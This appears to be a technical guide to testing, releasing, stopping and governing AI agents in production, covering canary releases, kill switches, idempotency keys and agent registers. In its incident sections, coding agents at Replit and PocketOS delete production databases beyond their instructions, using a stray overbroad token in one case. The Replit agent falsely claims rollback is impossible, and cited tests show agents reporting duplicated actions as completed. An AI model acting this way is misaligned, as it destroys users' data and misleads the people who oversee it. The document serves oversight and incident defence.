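One passed trial hardly distinguishes an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time from one that never fails. If trials are independent, the 90 per cent agent passes eight in a row only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸). Even five passes out of five on a task are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45 per cent.

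Two agents with the same average success rate of 90 per cent can also behave very differently. One might fail a random tenth of its attempts at every task, while the other always fails the same tenth of tasks. The second is much easier to manage because a company can send those tasks to people.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and scored their consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is a model's success rate on a task. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency remained low across all the models, although newer ones were much more accurate. The researchers suggest that companies require a minimum level of consistency before moving an agent beyond its pilot.

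Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, found a smaller gap between success on a single attempt and success on every attempt. The best of their 24 models solved 51 per cent of 750 tasks in all three attempts, and the strongest models' single-attempt success rates were only 7 to 8 percentage points higher. If every task were equally likely to fail, a model with a single-attempt rate of about 59 per cent would solve only about 20 per cent of tasks three times out of three. Most failures therefore came from tasks that a model failed repeatedly. The test used recorded tool results, which removes one source of variation, so live agents are probably less consistent.

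*Agentic Behavior Engineering* uses three to five trials per task and counts a task as passed only if every trial succeeds. Requiring every task in the suite to pass before release would be too strict. If an agent succeeds in 99 per cent of trials and runs 50 tasks three times each, all 150 trials will succeed only 22 per cent of the time, so this rule would usually reject a version identical to the current one. Comparing the new version with the old one on the same tasks avoids this problem.

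### Replaying recorded runs

Written tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of. A company that keeps full traces can also try a new version on past requests. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls the most useful form of this mock replay:

1. The new version receives the original request.
2. When it asks for a tool call, the replay program returns the recorded result and leaves the real tool alone.
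3. The program compares the new version's conclusions with the recorded ones.

The replay sends no refunds, and its only cost is running the model. The faulty policy agent's refund decisions were correct, so a program that compared only those decisions would have passed it. The replay also has to include the tool agent's next call to expose the wrong field names.

*NovaFabric* (2026) points out that hosted models drift, so rerunning an old prompt is a new experiment. A team testing a new version should rerun the old version too, because it may no longer reproduce its own recorded answers.

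Replay has a more serious problem when the new version makes a call that the old version never made, because the recording contains no result for it. For example, the new version might check whether the customer's bank details changed recently. This is an improvement, but the system that Kamiński and colleagues built returns an error for such calls and scores the new path as a failure. They accept this because live tools make comparisons unfair. When they re-executed 246 recorded runs with live tools, only 33 per cent of the completed calls gave the same result as before. Nearly all the others worked but returned something different.

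It is better to count runs that leave the recorded path as undecided and repeat them in a sandbox, a copy of the company's systems with no real customers. The new version behaves differently in these runs, so a test that ignored them would mostly confirm that nothing had changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes replaying only from the step that changed. This requires a record of which later events depended on that step, and ordinary traces often lack one.

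### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the new version receives a copy of each live request while the old version handles the request. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for automatic controllers, with the new controller only logging what it would have done.

Shadow testing suits agents less well because their later steps depend on earlier ones. When a shadow agent tries to issue a refund, the program has to stop it or make up a reply from the refund API. In a conversation, the customer answers the old version's question, which the new version may not have asked. The comparison is therefore most reliable up to the first consequential action. A person can review the cases where the two versions disagree, but this won't catch mistakes that both make.

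### The arithmetic of a staged release

In a staged release, also called a canary release, the new version handles a small share of real work. Nubank starts each version at 1 per cent of traffic. For the company with 10,000 refunds a day, that would be 100 runs a day.

Suppose the old version fails in 2 per cent of runs and the new one in 4 per cent. The company wants at most a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the power). The usual formula gives:

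```
runs per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.04 − 0.02)²
                 ≈ 1,140
```

At 100 runs a day, this takes over eleven days. The old version handles the other 9,900 refunds, so the company knows its failure rate well and needs only about 600 runs on the new version, which take six days. Large faults show up much sooner. By the formula, about 140 runs on each version are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2 to 10 per cent.

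These figures assume that somebody knows which runs failed. The detector from the earlier example catches 90 per cent of failures and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of good runs, so with it the versions would appear to fail in 6.7 and 8.4 per cent of runs. Telling those rates apart takes about 3,800 runs on each version, or 38 days.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises giving a new prompt 5 to 10 per cent of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. That is reasonable for a company with 10,000 runs a day. At 1,000 runs a day, the new prompt would get at most 200 runs in that time, and a doubling of the failure rate from 2 to 4 per cent would be detected only about 40 per cent of the time.

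Checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant difference also undermines the calculation, because ten checks raise the chance of a false alarm from 5 per cent to about 19. Sequential tests correct for repeated checks, and *AgentAssay* (2026) criticises an earlier testing tool for lacking one.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) raises the further problem that the incoming work may shift during the comparison. Anthropic has noticed test scores varying with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect. A company comparing two versions should therefore run them at the same time and assign customers to them at random.

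### Exposing real customers

Staged and full releases both experiment on customers, but a staged release exposes fewer of them to failures. If a new version fails on 4 per cent of refunds, a staged release covering 1,140 refunds causes about 23 more failures than the old version would have. A full release would cause 200 more each day.

This argument is weaker when a single failure can do great harm. For agents that change records, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests shadow operation or human approval of each action. Approving 100 refunds a day at two minutes each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the reviewers' decisions also provide the failure rate needed for the comparison. The paper also calls for an explicit stop condition and someone with authority to stop the release.

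Rolling back means restoring every part of the old version, including the prompt, tool descriptions and model. Restoring the old prompt but keeping the new tool descriptions creates a third version that nobody has tested. Rollback also depends on the provider still offering the old model.

### What Claude Code's tests missed

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes, none of which altered a model:

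| Released | Change | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | 7 April |
| 26 March | Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that went on clearing it every turn | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 | 20 April |

Tests of the lower reasoning effort correctly showed slightly worse results with much less delay, but Anthropic misjudged whether its users preferred better results or shorter delays. The company did not catch the bug in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test or its own daily use, partly because an unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions.

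The length limit passed weeks of internal tests, and only a broader set run afterwards showed a 3 per cent drop. If that means a fall from 80 to 77 per cent, detecting it would take about 2,900 unpaired trials of each version. The limit was also released on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, which would have made its effect harder to isolate. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to the system prompt broadly, and to gradually release any change that might make the agent less capable.

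The team should run the full test suite even after a small fix. Gupta and colleagues write that a fix to one step of a routine doesn't require retesting the entire prompt, but the Claude Code episode suggests that it does, since an instruction about length made the code worse. Small fixes are still easier to trace when something breaks.

Nubank reported that customer satisfaction with its card-delivery agent rose by 37 points, and that versions that did better in offline tests generally did better with customers. The starting version could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person, so much of the gain probably came from giving the agent useful tools. The bank compared only about ten later versions, many of which built on earlier ones, so the correlation provides less evidence about whether offline tests can detect a small regression.

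### Error budgets when correctness is uncertain

A service level objective is a target for the share of work that a service does properly over a period. The error budget is the number of failures that the target allows. If the objective is 99 per cent and an agent handles 300,000 refunds in a month, the budget for that month is 3,000 failures. Reliability engineers typically keep releasing new versions while some of the budget remains and pause releases when it runs out.

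*The CASE Framework* also proposes giving an agent less autonomy as its error budget shrinks. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that this budget should depend on how a system is used, not on which model it runs. It allows customer-facing systems five failures per 1,000 requests, with each failure weighted by severity.

All of this requires counting failures. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested how much the method of counting matters. Agents built on seven models had to copy a file to another storage site within 30 seconds and confirm that it had arrived. In 33 of 56 runs it arrived in time. Their results imply these success rates:

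| How a run counts as a success | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|
| The agent reports that it finished | 80% |
| No call failed and no alarm went off | 82% |
| A second model reads the transcript and approves | 23% |
| The file is there when the agent reports | 61% |
| The file arrives before the deadline | 59% |

With an objective of 75 per cent, the first two methods would show a healthy service even though four in ten runs were failing. Checking the storage once, when the agent reported, worked well here but accepted 9 of 16 failures when the task was to delete a file. Checking repeatedly until the deadline is the most dependable method, but it works only if success can be defined in advance in terms a program can check. Here the program compared file sizes, so it would have accepted a corrupted file of the right size.

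No such check exists for the expense agent's sightseeing tour, so people have to review a sample of runs. If they find ten failures in 1,000 random runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. For the refund agent, that would mean between 1,600 and 5,500 failures a month, against a budget of 3,000.

An automatic detector can check every run, but it makes errors. If 1 per cent of runs fail, the detector from the earlier example flags 5.85 per cent of all runs. The company can correct for false alarms if it knows how common they are. If it believes the false-alarm rate is 4 per cent when it is 5, it will estimate that 2.2 per cent of runs fail, more than twice the true rate.

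Error budgets work well for agents when they cover delay, cost and outcomes that a program can verify. When correctness depends on judgement, the company should treat the remaining budget as a range and shouldn't let software use it to expand an agent's autonomy. Letting software reduce autonomy is safer, but more human review uncovers more failures and uses up the budget faster, so a team that rarely checks its agent will seem to have plenty left.

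## Stopping agents and undoing what they did

Rolling back a bad agent version changes which version handles new requests, but runs of the bad version may still be in progress, and any refunds they have issued are already on their way to customers. The company has to stop those runs and then deal with what they did.

A kill switch lets a person stop one agent or a whole group at once, whereas circuit breakers and run budgets halt runs automatically. Stopping an agent can mean several different things, and none of them undoes its work:

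| Operation | What it does | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a run | Holds the next step until somebody resumes the run | Calls already sent |
| Halting a run | Ends the run for good | Calls already sent, and the agent's other runs |
| Shutting down a group | Ends all runs of the chosen agents and refuses new ones | Jobs those agents started elsewhere |
| Withdrawing credentials | Makes services refuse the agent's requests | The agent's program, which keeps running |
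| Restoring a checkpoint | Returns the agent to a saved state | Everything outside that state |
| Compensating | Offsets an earlier action with a new one | The fact that the earlier action happened |

Temporal makes software that runs long business processes, and its *Cancellation and termination* describes two ways to stop one. Cancellation sends the process a request to stop, so its code can release resources and undo earlier steps. Termination closes the process immediately without cleanup, which makes it the fallback for a process that no longer responds. For agents, prewritten code should do the cleanup, because a model that has just made a mistake may make another while repairing it.

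### Why the switch belongs outside the agent

The simplest stop control is a flag that the agent's program checks before each step. If a tool call hangs, the program never reaches the next check, and an agent with command-line access might be able to change the flag. An instruction in the prompt is even less reliable, since the model may not follow it.

The control should therefore be somewhere the agent can't change it, and one place is rarely enough. Killing the agent's process ends the loop but not a job the agent started on another server. Blocking the agent at the gateway cuts it off from its model, but a script it has already launched can keep running without the model. Withdrawing credentials stops that script from calling the refund API, unless it has another key. The flag is still useful for letting healthy runs finish cleanly.

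### A shutdown in order

Suppose the company discovers that its new policy agent approves refunds for customers who don't qualify. A shutdown of the whole refund system would go like this:

1. Refuse new runs and put incoming requests in a queue for people. Otherwise new runs keep replacing the old ones.
2. Cancel calls in progress.
3. Stop sub-agents and scheduled jobs, beginning with any agent that can start others.
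4. Withdraw the agents' credentials.
5. Preserve the traces, checkpoints and records of unfinished actions.

Cancelling a call doesn't guarantee that it had no effect. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server may ignore a cancellation if it has finished the work or can't cancel it, and the cancellation may arrive too late. The protocol also advises the client to ignore any response that arrives after the cancellation, but the company should still log that response because it may be the first sign that a refund went through.

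Sub-agents don't necessarily stop when their parent does. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, allows a program that receives a cancellation to cancel nested work too, but doesn't require it. Even a hard stop can leave work running. According to a reply in the Temporal forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, the server doesn't notify workers of a termination, so tasks they have already started continue. A nightly job, or a service that restarts crashed programs, can also start an agent again hours later.

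Withdrawing credentials comes fourth so that runs can finish or undo their current step. If an attacker controls the agent, or it is deleting data, the company should withdraw credentials first and accept more half-finished work. Either way, the program that settles unfinished transactions needs its own credentials, or the shutdown will lock it out too.

The traces should go to outside storage throughout the run, so the last step is just to protect them. This means suspending automatic deletion and copying anything that exists only on the agents' servers before somebody wipes those servers.

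### What Okta's controls stop

Okta, which sells sign-in and identity software, describes its kill switch for AI agents as a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues its access tokens. The agent can't get new tokens after that, but existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. If the refund agent's tokens last an hour and aren't revoked, it could issue about 400 more refunds, worth $12,500 in total, after being disabled.

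Okta's Universal Logout goes further by ending existing sessions. According to Okta's *Universal Logout revocations*, it can revoke session cookies, refresh tokens and access tokens that Okta issued to apps, but each app manages the tokens it issues. When agents act on behalf of users, it doesn't clear tokens from a customer's custom authorization servers. Ellison (2026) therefore overstates what it does by calling it "a functional kill switch for AI agents" in *Enterprises Are Running AI Agents in Production. Most Can't Control Them*.

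Okta's *Build Universal Logout for your app* explains that an app also needs an endpoint (an address where it accepts requests) to receive the logout. If the app's developers never built one, suspending the account at Okta doesn't end sessions already open in the app. Universal Logout doesn't stop the agent's program either, which can keep editing local files and spending money on model calls. If the agent uses an employee's login, withdrawing it also locks out the employee, which is another reason to give agents their own identities.

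### Restoring an agent doesn't restore the world

A checkpoint typically contains the conversation so far, the agent's position in its task and sometimes its files. Suppose the refund agent saves a checkpoint, pays a customer 1,299 and crashes before saving another. An agent restored from that checkpoint has no record of the payment, so it may pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found that none enforced exactly-once tool calls, which guarantee that each intended action happens only once.

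Resuming an agent's session often doesn't repeat actions the agent has already taken. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested agents with a tool that counted charges. With both OpenAI's agent kit and LangGraph, an agent that had charged once did not charge again when its session resumed. It did charge again when the run forked, meaning that a new branch started from an earlier checkpoint. Rewinding a run to just before a mistake is much like forking it, so a successful resume test doesn't show that rewinding is safe.

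Restoring an agent's state can also restore permission it has already used. An approval for one refund may look unused, and the agent may try to use it for another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports research that found five kinds of checkpoint failure across five frameworks. The demonstrations included a double payment and unauthorised mail forwarding.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, so the agent doesn't expect files that no longer exist. It also keeps a memory of earlier attempts to prevent the agent from repeating a failed approach, but it can't recover money already sent to a customer.

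### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request. It prevents a double refund as follows:

1. Before the payment, the program around the agent creates a key for this refund request, such as `refund-request-8812`, and saves it in a ledger outside the checkpoint.
2. The program sends the refund with the key. The payment service pays and stores the result under that key.
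3. The agent's process crashes before the answer arrives.
4. The resumed run takes the key from the ledger and sends the same request again.
5. The service recognises the key and returns the stored result without paying a second time.

Checking whether the first payment went through doesn't fully replace the key. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this in a simulation of six services, including billing and email. When a write had taken effect but its confirmation was lost, the strongest models duplicated it in 0.5 per cent of episodes, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56 per cent, because the check found nothing and the request took effect later. Waiting longer helped only partly. With delays of 40 seconds to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour before checking still led to duplicates in 16 per cent of episodes.

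In Li's tests, offering idempotency keys on every write cut duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1`. In a pilot with 17 episodes and one small model, Trofimov and Novikov (*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, 2026) found no detectable benefit from keys supplied by the model, because the model gave the same operation a new key. The program running the agent should therefore create the key and reuse it for retries.

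Deriving the key from the contents of the call is unreliable. Trofimov and Novikov examined 30 recoveries that had done harm, and such keys would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of them. In 30 episodes, the keys would also have matched writes that the task required. For example, two refunds of $20 on the same order may be a mistake, or the customer may have returned two identical items.

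### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

How much a company can undo depends on the action:

| Action | Class | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an address in a database | Reversible | Write back the old value | Anything that used the new address, such as a parcel already sent |
| Issuing a refund | Compensable | Charge the customer again, with their consent | The customer's trouble, any fees, and the risk that they refuse |
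| Sending an email | Irreversible | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first message |

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the system as well as the action. Deleting a database is reversible for two days if the provider keeps it that long, but irreversible if the provider immediately erases the only copy. An email that waits ten minutes in an outbox can be cancelled during that time. Delaying actions in this way is often the easiest safeguard to add.

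*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also has a class for partially compensable actions, which probably describes most refunds better.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) automates compensation using the saga, an older idea from databases that splits a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with an action that undoes it. The system logs every tool call. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, for example, the system first retries and looks for an alternative. If both fail, it uses the booking references in the log to cancel the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

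Fixed code controls the rollback, although a model may help find alternatives or missing pairs. Perera and colleagues report savings in time and tokens of 1.5 to 8 times or more on complex problems, compared with methods that rely on a model for recovery. If the system can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, so it would treat a sent email as harmless. It would be safer to treat an unknown tool as irreversible by default and ask a person.

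Leaving the agent to repair its own half-finished work is riskier. Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs in which the agent's code failed after some of its writes had taken effect. They estimate that about 25 per cent of the recoveries did harm, with a range of 16 to 34 per cent. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, and three emptied a shopping cart that existed before the run. Most of the runs came from older or smaller models, so current models may do better.

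Even successful compensation doesn't erase the original action. As Li puts it, "a refunded double charge was still charged".

### A shutdown between two steps

Suppose the refund system pays the customer through an outside payment service and then marks the order as refunded in the company's database. One database transaction can't cover both steps, because the payment service is a separate system. If the kill switch takes effect between them, the customer has the money but the order isn't marked as refunded, so another agent may refund it again or send a replacement.

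A better design first marks the order as "refund pending", which blocks other refunds and replacements. The program then records the payment and its key in the ledger before sending it. After a shutdown, a separate settlement program can work from the ledger:

| Payment in the ledger | What the settlement program does |
|---|---|
| Not started | Removes the "pending" mark and returns the request to the queue |
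| Confirmed | Marks the order as refunded |
| Sent, but no answer | Keeps the order pending and asks the payment service about the key |

Marking the order as refunded is correct even if the refund was a mistake, since the money has left. A person can then decide whether to ask for it back.

The unanswered payment is the difficult case. If the refund is due, the settlement program can resend it with the same key, and the customer will get it only once. The program first needs to check how long the payment service stores keys, because a repeat after that would count as a new payment. But the company shut the system down because it was approving refunds that customers weren't due, and resending one of those might pay it for the first time. Even if a query finds no payment, the original request could still arrive later, so the program has to keep the case open and check again until the service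 can confirm the outcome.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with the coding agent of Replit, which also hosted the app. The agent then deleted the production database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code, with eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing enforced these instructions.

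The agent's account of the damage was unreliable. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although the project was nine days old. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune describes the recovery as manual, possibly because Lemkin started the rollback himself.

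SaaStr calls the false claim a lie, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may just have made up an answer. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback, including for database changes. It also questions whether "production" is the right word for a quickly built personal project. Lemkin did want the records back, but the incident was smaller than many headlines suggested.

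Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases. Replit also improved its restore functions, gave the agent access to the documentation and began work on a planning mode that doesn't change code. NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. The separation is the most important change because it doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. SaaStr notes that a planning mode doesn't enforce a code freeze.

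The separation also changed how recovery works. According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory, but not the production database. The production database has its own history, which covers seven days by default and up to 28 on some plans. Restoring from that history replaces the live data, so the app loses anything customers entered after the chosen moment.

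### PocketOS, April 2026

A later case is better documented because both the customer, PocketOS, and its hosting provider published accounts. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credentials problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

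The agent had found an access token for the hosting provider, Railway, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it worked for the whole account. Crane says Railway had no way to limit a token's access. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. Railway's dashboard let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API deleted the volume at once. The same request also made the backups appear to be gone.

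More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The payment system continued to bill newer customers who were missing from the restored database. Railway later recovered the lost data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware.

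Railway then gave its API the same 48-hour delay, and Abdelwahab writes that the issue can't happen again. That claim is reasonable for deleted volumes, but the delay doesn't cover every kind of data loss. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted tables with a database command asked for the same rescue and learned that their situation was very different.

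### Incident practice

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive and head of solutions through public posts on X. A company should instead prepare a contact list in advance: the agent's on-call engineer, the person responsible for each system the agent can change, the security team if credentials may have leaked, and the emergency contacts of outside providers. Since Okta's switch doesn't trigger automatically, Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure for responding to them.

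Anyone on duty should be able to pause an agent without asking permission. If an agent issues 10,000 refunds a day, pausing it by mistake for half an hour delays about 200 refunds. Waiting half an hour for a manager lets it issue about 200 that may be wrong. Restarting it should require approval from its owner, who can confirm that the cause is fixed and the unfinished transactions are settled.

Responders shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them what happened or what they can recover, because the payment service's records and the provider's backup list are better evidence. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent's claim of this kind. In Li's tests, agents that had duplicated an action reported the task as completed 90 per cent of the time.

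A team can rehearse a stop using test accounts in a sandbox. They start several refunds, stop the system partway through, and measure the time from the decision to stop to the last outside action. They then check whether an old access token still works, wait to see whether a scheduled job restarts anything, and confirm that each refund went out at most once. One drill should include a payment that takes effect after it was cancelled, and another should include an agent program that doesn't respond.

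The team should also restore a backup into an empty database and compare its newest records with those in the live system. PocketOS learned during the incident that its latest recoverable backup was three months old, which it could have found out beforehand with such a test.

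## Registers, named owners and outside rules

Someone who has to stop an agent at night needs to know who owns it, what it can reach and what depends on it. This is much easier to find out if the organisation already practises deployment governance, which means deciding which agents may operate, for what purpose, under whose responsibility and until when. The basic tool is an agent register, a list of the organisation's agents. Governments have also begun to publish rules and guidance that affect these decisions.

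### What a register entry contains

The four agents in the refund system have different permissions, so each needs its own entry. The entry for the tool agent, which pays the refunds, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | `refund-tool`, with its own account in the sign-in system |
| Purpose | Paying refunds that the policy agent has approved |
| Owner | The head of refunds, by name, and a named deputy |
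| Technical contact | The payments team's on-call engineer |
| Version | Current model, prompts and tool descriptions |
| Permissions | Issuing refunds, with a person's approval above $500 |
| Connections | Receives work from the planner and policy agents; calls the refund API |
| Spending | Shares the refund run's budget of $2, which customer service pays |
| Risk class | High, because it moves money |
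| Legal assessment | Outside the EU AI Act's high-risk list; date and name of the assessor |
| Emergency stop | Anyone on duty may pause it; the owner approves a restart |
| End date | 1 March 2027, unless the owner renews it after a review |

The purpose listed in the register has to be narrow enough for a reviewer to notice when the agent goes beyond it. "Helping with customer service" would cover almost anything. The version and permissions should come automatically from the systems that release and restrict the agent, since details typed in by hand will be wrong after the next update. Only a person can supply the purpose, the owner and the end date.

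### Agents missing from the register

Most unregistered agents probably aren't hidden on purpose. An employee builds one to sort invoices, and colleagues come to rely on it. A trial continues after the project ends, or a vendor adds an agent to software the company already uses. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls this uncontrolled spread "agent sprawl".

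A company can look for these agents in several places, each with its own gaps:

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway logs and provider keys | Programs that call models | Agents that use personal accounts |
| Bills and expense claims | Subscriptions that nobody registered | Free tools, and agents inside other products |
| Sign-in records | Programs with access to company mail or files | Agents that use an employee's own login |
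| Recording on company computers | Coding agents and scripts | Agents on a vendor's servers |

Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Suppose 60 agents appear in the gateway logs and 50 in the bills, with 40 in both. The bills therefore include two thirds of the agents in the logs. If they also include two thirds of all the company's agents, the company has about 75. The two lists contain 70 different agents, so about five remain unknown. This assumes that the searches miss agents independently. An agent on an employee's personal account is likely to be missing from both, so the true number is probably higher.

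### Sorting by risk

IMDA separates the factors that make a failure more harmful, such as access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse, from those that make it more likely, such as a complex task or exposure to untrusted websites. A case study in its framework shows how one company turned similar questions into rules. Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether the action was reversible and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

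| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act alone, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer approves |
| 10% | Security changes, production releases | Nothing |

The scheme is easy to apply, but it is doubtful that first-tier actions are "fully reversible". If an impostor gets a password reset, the company can change the password again, but the impostor may already have copied the mailbox. Dayos classifies the reset by its effect on the account, but the harm comes from what the new password gives access to. A reset for an administrator should therefore be in a higher tier than one for a trainee.

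### Review and retirement

Sorting agents by risk keeps regular reviews manageable. Suppose a company has 200 agents, of which 20 are high-risk and 60 are medium-risk. If it spends three hours on each high-risk agent every quarter, one hour on each medium-risk agent twice a year and 15 minutes on each of the rest once a year, reviews take 390 hours a year. Giving every agent the three-hour quarterly review would take 2,400 hours, more than one full-time employee works in a year.

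A reviewer should ask whether anyone still uses the agent, whether its purpose has changed, and which permissions it has used since the last review. Unused permissions can be removed. Some changes need a review before the scheduled date, and IMDA recommends defining events that trigger one, including a new model, a modified tool or a drop in performance. It cites prompt refinements as a minor change that may need only a light review. That seems too lenient, given that one instruction about length made Claude Code measurably worse.

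An agent with an end date is retired unless someone makes the case for keeping it. But refunds would also stop if the owner forgot to renew the tool agent, so the register should warn the owner and deputy well in advance, and requests should go to people if the agent does stop. People can only take over if they still know how to do the work, so IMDA recommends training that preserves those skills.

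To retire an agent, the team follows the steps for an orderly shutdown and also removes the agent from other agents' tool lists, deletes its scheduled jobs and cancels every key it held. The agent's entry should stay in the register, marked as retired, because someone may later need to find out who was responsible for a refund.

### When the owner leaves

Suppose the analyst who built the invoice agent resigns. If the agent uses the analyst's login, it stops when the company closes the account. If it has its own key, it keeps running and sends its alerts to a mailbox that nobody reads, which is more dangerous because everything appears normal.

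When an agent's owner gives notice, the staff database should automatically update the register. Each of that person's agents then needs a new owner who explicitly accepts it. If nobody has accepted a high-risk agent by the owner's last day, the company should pause it. A low-risk agent can pass to the owner's manager for two weeks, then stop if it still has no permanent owner.

IMDA's framework allows a company to tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A department is still there when an employee resigns, but no specific person may be responsible for an alert sent to the whole department. A supervising agent can't take responsibility, so the chain of responsibility has to end with a person. Recording both a person and a department keeps an owner on record after a resignation and usually gives alerts a specific recipient.

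### A run across three departments

A harder case arises when every agent has an owner and the result is still wrong. Customer service's planner agent receives a complaint about a defective product. Finance's tool agent pays the customer 1,299, and the warehouse's agent also sends a replacement. Each agent stayed within its permissions, but the customer was compensated twice.

A workable rule is that the owner of the agent that started the run answers for the result, and the other owners answer for their own agents' steps. Customer service would then have to correct the plan and deal with the customer. Finance would share the blame only if its agent had skipped a required check. Any of the three departments could pause the run, but customer service would approve the restart. The run's trace should carry the responsible owner's name, or each department will look up a different entry.

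PwC Singapore divides responsibility in a similar way for a three-agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. According to its case study in IMDA's framework, the use case owner remains accountable for responsible use. A risk team advises on controls, the developers monitor the system and manage model changes, and users check each draft before they use it. This case is easier than the refund because the system only produces drafts.

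The register can't settle responsibility between companies. Code Partners' *When AI Starts Acting*, a consultancy's critique of the framework, describes a procurement agent negotiating with a supplier's sales agent. Neither company can look up the other's entry, so they have to agree on responsibility in a contract. For agents from vendors, IMDA recommends setting contract terms on security, performance and data protection, and asking for features such as logs of tool calls. If the vendor can't provide these, IMDA suggests giving the agent a narrower task or choosing another product.

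### Singapore's framework

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, calls it the world's first comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. It has four parts:

- Assessing and bounding risks: choosing suitable tasks and limiting the agent's tools, data and autonomy.
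- Making people accountable: dividing responsibilities and deciding which actions need approval.
- Technical controls and processes: testing agents, releasing them gradually and monitoring them.
- End-user responsibility: telling users what an agent can do and whom to contact, and training staff who work with agents.

Following the framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Most of the recommendations correspond to an operational control, though a company has to choose the numbers itself:

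| Recommendation | Control that would satisfy it | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Issue and track all agent identities centrally | A register connected to the sign-in system | How to find agents outside it |
| Prefer fixed limits to instructions in a prompt | A policy check at a gateway | Where to set the limits |
| Require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions | An approval gate | Which actions qualify |
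| Test whole workflows repeatedly | A regression suite with several trials per task | How many trials, and what pass rate |
| Release agents gradually by user, tool or system | A staged release | How long each stage lasts |
| Set alert thresholds and halt serious failures | Monitoring, a circuit breaker and a kill switch | The thresholds, and how fast a stop must be |
| Prevent the deletion of records of failures | An audit record | How long to keep it |

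These choices greatly affect how many refunds need a person's approval. IMDA gives payments as an example of irreversible actions that may need approval, which, taken literally, would send all 10,000 daily refunds to a person. Elsewhere, IMDA describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The refund policy's $500 threshold fits that description, as would a threshold of $50 or $5,000.

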